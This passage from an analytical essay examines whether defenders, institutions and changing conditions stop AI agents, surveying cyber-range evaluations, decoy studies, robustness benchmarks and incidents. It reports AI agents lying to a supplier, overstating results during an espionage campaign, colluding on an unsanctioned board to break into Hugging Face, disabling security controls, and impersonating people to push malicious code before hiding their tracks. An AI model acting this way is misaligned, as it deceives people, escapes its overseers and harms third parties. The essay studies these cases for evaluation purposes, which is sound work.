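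Memory may have been part of the trouble. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned before acting. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot things it needed to know. The model was the same at both settings, so a fixed gap in its knowledge cannot explain the whole difference.

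The models of September 2026 behave less like eager assistants. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. It also refused refunds to customers, as Grok 4.7 did in most cases. The instructions, which count only the final bank balance, may explain part of this change. Some models also identify their setting as a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes another Claude model that considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Toughness with simulated customers might therefore not carry over to real ones.

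Being tough is also not enough to run a business well. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games but lost to GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid $655. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000 in a year. Even GPT-6 Sol's solo result is less than a quarter of that.

We cannot infer from the simulated results whether these models would see through forged board minutes, because the simulations tested them against dishonest suppliers and rival machines instead. The surest way to find out would be to repeat the newsroom trial with GPT-6 Sol or Opus 5.5. Agents have so far struggled in real markets even without saboteurs. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent and run their own online businesses. The fifteen shops it lists had made twelve sales in total, and ten had sold nothing. All fifteen had lost money, between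 $18 and $503 each.

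## Network defenders against AI attackers

The people who outwitted the shop agents mostly did it for fun, but companies and governments pay staff to keep intruders out of their networks, which makes computer attack the closest real case to the one the argument describes. An attack also takes many steps, because an intruder who gets into one machine usually has to get through several more before reaching anything valuable. The intruder can't see most of the network and has to find out which machines exist, which of them trust one another and whether anybody is watching. Meanwhile, the defenders can disconnect a machine or cancel a password, which makes the intruder's picture of the network wrong.

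Defenders can also harden a network, which means closing its weaknesses before anyone attacks, for example by installing updates and limiting what each account can do. They do this with attackers in mind, but most of the obstacles they create don't adapt to what an intruder does. An active defender is a person or system that watches the network during an attack and responds. The best-known tests of AI attackers have had no active defender, and the earlier ones also had little hardening.

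### From two steps to a complete attack

Many of these tests take place in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built several. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network, and 7 to take over Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system.

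AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 of the corporate attack's 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. The best run completed 22 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack, so the remaining ten would take about three times as long per step. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

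In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the same budget of 100 million tokens. It failed on the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

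AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the model had finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the rise from three completions to six could be luck, but no earlier model had finished the industrial attack.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

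The designers of these ranges had planted routes for attackers to find. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). The network's protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on individual computers (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

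The prediction had failed by December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research department's systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that an unrelated fault did not cut short, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but the gap between the older model and the newer ones is too large to be chance.

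GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An agent that works this way can start with a poor picture of a network and correct it as it goes, which the taxi models could not do. But a security team might notice any of these experiments, and Zero Energy had no such team.

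Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and an important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. A set-up mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although the models had no passwords. On the other hand, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a larger budget might have made the models more effective.

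In April, AISI wrote that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that a model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In May, it repeated that its evidence did not show how models' attack abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. Zero Energy added defensive software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.

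The missing penalty for detection could make a large difference. If each of 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, an intruder would complete them all undetected only about 19 percent of the time. An agent whose failed attempts also risked raising alarms would go undetected even less often, yet it can still get a full score on these ranges.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar distinction after the Zero Energy results. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the results neither prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security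 practices the NCSC commonly finds, so many real companies may offer less resistance than the simulation did.

### RAND's case for active defenders

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests without defenders are losing their usefulness. Their employer, the research institute RAND, had earlier given people a set of hacking puzzles and let them use chatbots available in August 2025. Even with eight hours, the participants almost never solved the harder puzzles. The researchers then gave the same set to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved every puzzle, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of computer security.

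When nearly every capable model passes a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them. RAND expects this to happen soon with ranges full of passive, vulnerable machines, and concludes that assessments will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. A test that measures only attack also leaves out the help AI gives defenders, so it may exaggerate how much AI changes the relative strength of attackers and defenders.

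Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that such assessments cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. Scores are therefore hard to compare. An agent that breaks in 30 percent of the time against a tired night shift may be much weaker than one that does so against a first-rate team. A fair comparison would need the same defenders, or defenders of known skill, for every model.

### Putting a defender in the network

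The most direct comparison is in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was an agent built on Opus 4.6. In two of the networks, it had an hour to capture "flags", tokens hidden on the machines as proof that it had reached them. The defending agents could change settings, block traffic and shut down suspicious programs during the attack.

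| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine did little more than delay the attacker, which used another machine with the same weakness. In the smaller network, the attacker captured the first flag after 29 minutes without a defender, and after 38 or 53 minutes with one, depending on which model was defending.

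The zeros in the bottom rows are weaker evidence for resistance than they appear, because the defenders of the larger network achieved them by blocking traffic so completely that every server became unreachable. A hospital or an online shop could not defend itself like that for long, because it would lock out its own patients or customers. Even an attacker with a perfect model of the network would have captured nothing. The result therefore shows that a defender can block all access, but reveals little about whether the attacker's model of the network was fragmented.

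Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic ranges, where the defenders had a 30-minute head start. In a military scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when it was alone and none against a defender. In a company network, a defender based on Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster in that company network, yet lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. The early detection evidently helped little because the model then responded badly, failing to replace passwords and locking itself out.

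These defenders also had advantages that few real defenders have, including full documentation and administrator passwords for everything they protected. The paper gives one result for each arrangement in the table, so the variation between runs is unknown. Several of the researchers work for a security company or for the firm that supplied the realistic ranges, and both companies have a commercial interest in the approach.

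Attack-and-defence contests, in which each side protects its own machines while attacking the other's, are another possible test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite earlier work by Balassone and others that ran AI attackers and defenders simultaneously in such contests and found no statistically significant difference in performance between them. This comparison doesn't give the attackers' success rate with the defence removed.

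### Automatic controls and alarms

Automatic security controls fall between a hardened network and an active defender, because they react to an intruder but follow fixed rules. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents could keep their access to a system after breaking in. Switching on the systems' built-in controls substantially reduced every agent's success on the same 128 tasks. The best agent then succeeded on 17 tasks (13.3 percent), with three attempts at each.

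The agents often mistook a security rule's refusal for an ordinary error and kept trying variations of an action that the rule would never allow. Of the findings about AI attackers, this one comes closest to what the claim about resistance predicts, because the obstacle exposed a mistake in the agents' picture of the system and that mistake kept them from recovering. But some agents worked out what was blocking them and disabled it.

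Avoiding detection may be a separate skill from breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scored the model at 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent. On evasion, the two models scored about the same, at 52 and 51 percent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents could sometimes get past the defences on a machine but left warning signals under defensive pressure, and that their results varied widely between runs. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy results, although "hardened" may not mean the same thing in both tests.

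AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of several models on a copy of AISI's research platform, starting from an ordinary researcher's access. One model chained five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens. The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour. The exercise tested only detection, so it does not show whether staff acting on the more advanced system's alerts would have caught the agent in time.

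Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared how well AI agents and ten security professionals found weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The network had firewalls, strict updating and, on its more sensitive systems, intrusion detection. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall with nine valid findings, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

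ARTEMIS faced real defences but no determined opponent. A member of the university's IT department watched the logs for problems, and the participants had permission to be on the network. There was no undefended copy of the network to test, so the study gives no success rate for comparison. Two in eleven submissions were false alarms. A false alarm does little harm in a report, but acting on one in a hostile network could give the agent away.

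### Decoys

Some defenders try to give attackers a false picture of the network by planting fake machines, files or passwords. No legitimate user should touch these decoys, so using one exposes the attacker. *Rouxii* (2026) summarises the evidence on human attackers. In one set of results, decoys reduced the chance of identifying a true weakness by about 22 percent on average. In a study of 130 professionals, attackers who were merely told that there might be decoys made less progress and expended more effort. The AI attack agents that *Rouxii* examined had no explicit way to tell real services from fake ones.

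This suggests that decoys should work very well on AI agents, but Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, found a more limited benefit. The agents had to extract protected records from a mock service that leaked a working key. There were 20 sessions under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Records extracted | Agent caught and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak open, no decoy | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
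| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak alone prevented every theft. Adding the fake key provided a reliable alarm but no measurable further protection for the records. The alarm would be valuable against an intruder who might otherwise look for another way in. With no thefts in only 20 sessions, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 16 percent.

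In an earlier trial that left the real weakness open, a somewhat larger model ignored the decoys placed beside the leak, took the genuine key and extracted the records within six requests. Its ignorance of the decoys did not matter because it had no need to explore. However, the trial included only one session for each type of decoy, and all of Ghifiardi's models were far smaller than the ones that beat Zero Energy.

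Decoys can also catch legitimate AI agents. In another trial, one such agent already had the correct key but chose the fake one it found, and the system cut it off. The usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys therefore becomes less safe as companies give more of their own work to AI agents.

### Espionage with a human in charge

The targets of the real intrusions of 2025 and 2026 had not agreed to take part in a test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

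Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors slowed the campaign even though no defender provoked them. An agent acting alone might have based its next steps on the false results.

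The best-documented resistance came from Anthropic, which closed the group's accounts and warned the affected organisations. This came too late for those already breached. It is unclear from Anthropic's account how many of the others escaped because their staff fought back and how many because the attack failed.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. They reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, investigated the episode in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

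OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely source until 20 July. The agents may have met obstacles, but the defence came too late to keep them out of the database. The number of agents may have helped, since one agent's failure might not matter if another could learn from it. OpenAI says that Astra, the more capable model it was then preparing, took no part.

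After the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting attacks after the fact would not be enough. His warning applies especially when attackers can finish within hours and victims need days to trace what happened.

### The maintainer who refused

The third case is the clearest example of a person stopping an agent. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs in July 2026 in which seven models with access to the open internet had to solve security challenges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

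In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

The refusal kept the code out, but the agent kept going. AISI ended the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

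The agent's defeat is weak evidence that it had a poor model of people, because a cautious maintainer might also have turned away a well-informed human impostor. The agent's reaction to being blocked is more troubling for anyone who relies on resistance. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. An obstacle in a simulated network may therefore have led an agent to look for easier targets among real people. Faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct ones.

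Several governments have also suffered AI-assisted attacks. The Jakarta Post mentions the Canadian government and the European Commission among the victims, and Engadget reports that one such attack took down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. Neither article describes how much the AI did by itself or what the defenders did, so we can't tell from these cases whether resistance works against autonomous agents.

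### How much depends on undefended ranges

None of these tests set one of the most capable agents against a human security team trying to stop it. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) calls the lack of knowledge about agents under "dynamic, responsive countermeasures" a "critical gap". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests on company and military networks come closest to filling it, but their defenders were AI agents and their attacker was a model from February 2026.

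Anyone who infers from Zero Energy that the newest models could beat a well-staffed company is assuming that skill against a hardened network carries over to one that people are actively defending. Irregular's flat evasion scores give some reason to doubt this, though a comparison of two models on one company's tests is thin evidence. OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" level of cyber capability has a similar limit, since it refers to attacks on "hardened" targets but doesn't require anyone to be defending them at the time.

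It is also unsafe to assume that AI defenders will hold against newer models because they held against Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed on average half the steps of AISI's undefended corporate range, and ten months later newer models from a rival company were getting through a hardened one every time. The newer models would also fail against a server that nobody can reach, but a company has to keep most of its servers reachable, and a better attacker would have an advantage against those.

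Even where defence clearly worked, it did so mostly by closing routes, which would also stop an attacker with an accurate world model. The agents that misread refusals or trusted a fake key are better evidence that wrong beliefs can hurt an attacker, but they faced fixed rules or a planted trap. The control described earlier, an identical agent with an accurate map, would help show how much the attacker's model matters, but researchers would have to update the map as the defenders changed the network.

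AISI promised in April 2026 to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The changes to Zero Energy that Mathur describes are stronger isolation and a choice of starting outside or inside the network.

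## Changing conditions and institutional obstacles

An agent often has to change its plans because of obstacles that no one created to stop it, such as an out-of-date price list or a form that needs a second signature. If these obstacles were enough to defeat agents with fragmented world models, the argument about resistance would hardly need to involve opponents.

### Faulty information in office work

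*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten recent language models handle faulty information. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, whose tasks require several software tools.

The researchers made twelve altered versions of every task, each with one fault in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the notes carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. In each place, they removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or inserted something false. The goal stayed the same and the task could still be solved, although an agent might have to ask a simulated user for missing information.

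The table shows scores for five of the models and the average for all ten. APEX-Agents awards partial credit, while Toolathlon counts only complete successes.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
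| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

All ten models lost points on both collections, but good results on the original tasks did not predict small losses. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest score on the original APEX-Agents tasks and lost almost half of that score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is one point away from Flash on a general index of capability, lost less than a twentieth of its score. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, though the link between capability and robustness was too weak to rule out chance.

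In the professional tasks, altered procedures did the most damage. In Toolathlon, removing something from the user's request was by far the worst alteration. An agent could recover by asking a question, so many of these failures probably occurred because the agent didn't see that it needed to ask.

Small faults could also do more harm than large ones. For one model, Hunyuan 3 High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by only about 5. These figures are rough because there were only around twenty cases of each kind. A likely reason is that a tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool.

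To find out whether agents noticed the faults, Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It briefly expressed doubt in two, and in the last it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. It did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that somebody had altered its instructions or data. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer.

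This audit probably makes agents look less observant than they are. It covers only failures, so it leaves out any run in which the agent noticed the fault and recovered. The audited model also had the largest loss on APEX-Agents, but only ten of the 30 audited runs came from APEX-Agents. Those ten can account for only a small part of that loss, which was 41 points over about 300 runs.

### Renamed objects and shifting rules

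Even a change of vocabulary can impair an agent's performance. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on chores in a simulated home, where the agent receives a text message about the result of each action. They replaced the names of 32 objects in these messages with synonyms but left the home and the available commands unchanged. For example, an agent might read that a ladle was on the "worktop" but still have to choose the command that named the "countertop".

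The score of an agent using ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning with acting, fell from 55.3 to 30.0. The score of WorldMind, the researchers' own agent, fell from 63.0 to 46.7. These scores include partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates. WorldMind predicts the result of each action and writes itself a rule when a prediction is wrong. Its smaller drop suggests that learning from wrong predictions helps, but its scores ranged from 53.3 to 73.3 when the tasks were shuffled, so the difference could be noise.

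Ren and colleagues did not measure whether the agents noticed the new names. The scores without renaming match those the paper reports elsewhere for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old. A current model might have little trouble with synonyms.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* uses a grid puzzle in which the environment itself changes. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 squares around it and has to discover what some of the tiles do. Every 25 steps, a hidden "weather" setting can change how reliable the agent's actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game can move the agent to another square, and after 100 steps the agent's movement and sensing can get worse.

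Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. Their success rates were:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

All the disturbances were active in all of these games, so the table does not separate the difficulty caused by change from the difficulty of the puzzle itself. The researchers also varied one disturbance at a time with the others switched off. Some disturbances helped. GPT-5.2, for example, won nearly every game when the puzzle moved it every ten steps, perhaps because each move showed it a new part of the grid. But each setting had only five games, so a few lucky wins could produce such a result.

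The puzzle is also a poor test of whether agents notice change unprompted. Unlike most real environments, it came with instructions warning that the world might change and a log of recent events that could explicitly record a shift.

### A clean-up command on the wrong machine

Some changes of environment produce no warning at all. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, discuss agents that check a computer command before running it by asking a second model to predict the result. This second model is a text-based world model. In the paper's example, which is an illustration and not a real incident, its prediction goes wrong as follows:

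1. A script deletes leftover files from a folder called "bin" inside a software project.
2. The script does not spell out where the project is. It uses a variable that GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, sets to the project's location.
3. The world model assumes that the variable has its usual value and predicts that only the leftover files will disappear.
4. On the agent's machine, nobody has set the variable, so the computer reads it as blank. The path now leads to the machine's main "bin" folder, which holds basic programs of the operating system, and the command deletes those.

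The prediction would have been correct on GitHub Actions. The world model may have represented that service consistently but misidentified the machine the agent was using. Such a failure is weak evidence that the world model is fragmented, as with the taxi model that lost track of its position on an accurate map.

Printing the variable before running the script would have revealed the mistake. Feedback after the deletion comes too late, because the script may have deleted the programs needed to restore the machine.

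### METR's messiness score

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR tried to measure how much such complications matter. Its raters scored software and machine-learning tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that tend to make real work harder than a typical test, and gave each task one point for every factor that applied. One factor is an environment that changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing. Another is competition against agents or programs that exploit the agent's mistakes.

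The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. If that pattern continued beyond the tasks METR tested, which it may not, a task scoring 9 would have a success rate about 47 percentage points lower than a task of the same length with an average score.

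The 8-point figure combines all the factors, so it does not measure how much harm a changing environment or an opponent does on its own. METR notes that none of its tasks required competing with people or other agents. Some required the agent to defeat an opposing strategy, but a fixed program presumably carried out that strategy. The raters chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the 8-point effect.

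However, among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messier and tidier tasks. If agents improve similarly at handling detours in general, their weakness under changed conditions may be temporary.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic lights went dark while Waymo's driverless taxis were on the road.

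Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. That Saturday, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which fits the SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals. The SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, and one car can stop several times.

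At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency crews 31 times, and that one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

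A backlog like this can grow quickly even if demand is slightly higher than capacity. If the cars send 20 requests a minute and the staff can answer 15, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait 20 minutes. Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a poor system for sorting requests could make the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which staff dealt with them may have mattered.

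Chance detours usually affect scattered cars, but the power cut put every car in the affected area into the same unusual situation at once. Waymo says its confirmation system had worked in smaller outages, so a good record with isolated disturbances was poor evidence of how the system would handle a large one.

The cars applied the rule for dark traffic lights thousands of times, so their model of the road does not seem to have been the main problem. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, calls the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. But the cars may have lacked the information that the lights were out across a whole district. Waymo has since begun giving them data on regional outages so that they cross such junctions more decisively.

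### Institutions as detours

Waymo's confirmation request was a small approval procedure, and it delayed cars that could usually have driven on by themselves. Banks, courts and licensing offices have much longer procedures. These could push an agent off course if, for example, its owner asked it to open a small café.

The first obstacle is that the bank will not open an account until a person proves their identity. The agent can fill in the form, but it has no passport, so it has to involve its owner. This is a minor delay if the agent planned for it, but if it has already promised to pay a supplier that afternoon, it may be unable to keep that promise.

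The agent also has to wait six weeks for a food licence, but the supplier's price offer expires after 30 days, so a plan that was correct on the first day no longer works when the licence arrives. Waiting periods therefore test whether an agent keeps its world model up to date, including the parts it settled early on.

Some steps need approval from a person who may refuse. If the landlord has to agree to a new kitchen vent, the agent needs another plan in case he says no. The agent also has to know whose approval counts. The agents that obeyed forged board minutes in the Wall Street Journal's shop trial judged this badly.

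Conflicting rules should be especially hard for an agent with a fragmented world model. Suppose the licensing office requires a signed lease before it considers an application, but the landlord won't sign until he sees the licence. The agent may know both rules and still go back and forth between the office and the landlord. To resolve the conflict, it has to recognise that each requirement depends on the other and propose a solution, such as a lease that takes effect only if the licence is granted.

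Liability works differently because it usually doesn't stop an action when it happens. If the agent hires a cook for less than the minimum wage, the cook may start work the next day, and the legal claim may arrive a year later. Until then, an agent that learns by trial and error would see nothing wrong. Liability therefore mostly deters agents that can predict it, while those that can't carry on for a while. The claim about resistance requires the opposite, at least until the owner has to pay and takes away the agent's authority to hire.

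### Why a rulebook is easier to beat than an opponent

Institutional obstacles are often documented. A licensing office publishes its requirements and asks most applicants the same questions, so a developer can train an agent on the procedure in advance. An agent that gets through once has a good chance of getting through again. The office does not search for questions the agent will get wrong, whereas researchers searched for new attacks on KataGo after its developers had trained it against a known one.

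Common procedures may even be well covered in language models' training text, which presumably includes plenty of official guidance and complaints from people who tried to follow it. A long, tedious procedure could therefore involve less distribution shift than a short conversation with a determined stranger.

But documentation helps an agent only if the agent reads it. METR describes a task in which agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface and knew there was a guide on the same machine. Even the agents that succeeded typically began by guessing and opened the guide only after an error. A wrong guess in a programming task wastes a few seconds, but if each rejected application delays the café by another six weeks, three wrong guesses delay it by more than four months.

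Documents can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that relies on an outdated policy and approves a refund that the current rules forbid. The outdated policy makes this mistake more likely, since an agent without any policy document might have asked first.

The line between an institution and an opponent is not always sharp. Many identity checks follow fixed rules, but their designers had fraudsters in mind, and a bank may tighten its checks after it discovers a new trick. Institutions are most predictable for agents that attract no attention, because an approval step gives a person the chance to become suspicious and resist, as the open-source maintainer did by refusing the Mythos 5 agent's code.

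There is little evidence on how agents handle real procedures. The closest result is Xu and colleagues' finding that altered procedures did the most damage in banking, consulting and legal tasks. This suggests that agents depend heavily on accurate instructions, but the agents in that study never had to prove who they were, wait for weeks or answer for a mistake in court. METR's messiness factors include irreversible mistakes and limited resources, both common in dealings with institutions, but its results do not separate these two from the other factors. The Waymo case involved a real approval step, but the company had set it up for its own cars. The cars were delayed because the staff could not keep pace, and a car with a perfect model of the city would have waited just as long.

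A more direct test would have two copies of an agent file the same applications but give only one copy a complete and current guide. The waiting periods and identity checks would slow both copies equally. If the copy without the guide had many more applications rejected, the likely cause would be gaps in its knowledge of the procedure.

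## Whether resistance stops agents that can observe, retry and choose their ground

The main reply to the claim about resistance is that an agent may manage without a coherent world model if it looks again after each step, keeps notes and makes new plans, especially if it can start again after a failure or try somewhere else. For example, an agent that applies for a food licence without a guide to the rules can still open its café if it reads each rejection letter, corrects the form and applies again, and it may also be able to open the café in a different town.

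### A map outside the model

A language model has no memory of earlier steps unless they appear in the text it receives. An agent, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, therefore combines the model with a "harness", ordinary computer code that calls the model, runs the tools it selects and tracks the state of the task. The harness runs the model through repeated rounds of reasoning, acting and observing. It can also keep a map in a file, so the agent can correct its picture of the world without changing the model.

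Suppose a driver's map shows ten streets that don't exist. She plans a route, and when she reaches a junction where a street is missing, she crosses that street off the map and plans again from there. She has to cross off each false street only once, so she replans at most ten times over any number of trips. The taxi networks couldn't recover this way, because a trip ended at the first attempt to take an invented street.

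The driver's method works if she can see that a street is missing, the streets stay as they are, and she can always turn back. An opponent can put up a false sign, close streets after she has recorded them as open, or make a wrong turn irreversible. Her notes can also preserve her own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which agents' stored experiences spread old errors to new tasks.

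### How often agents recover

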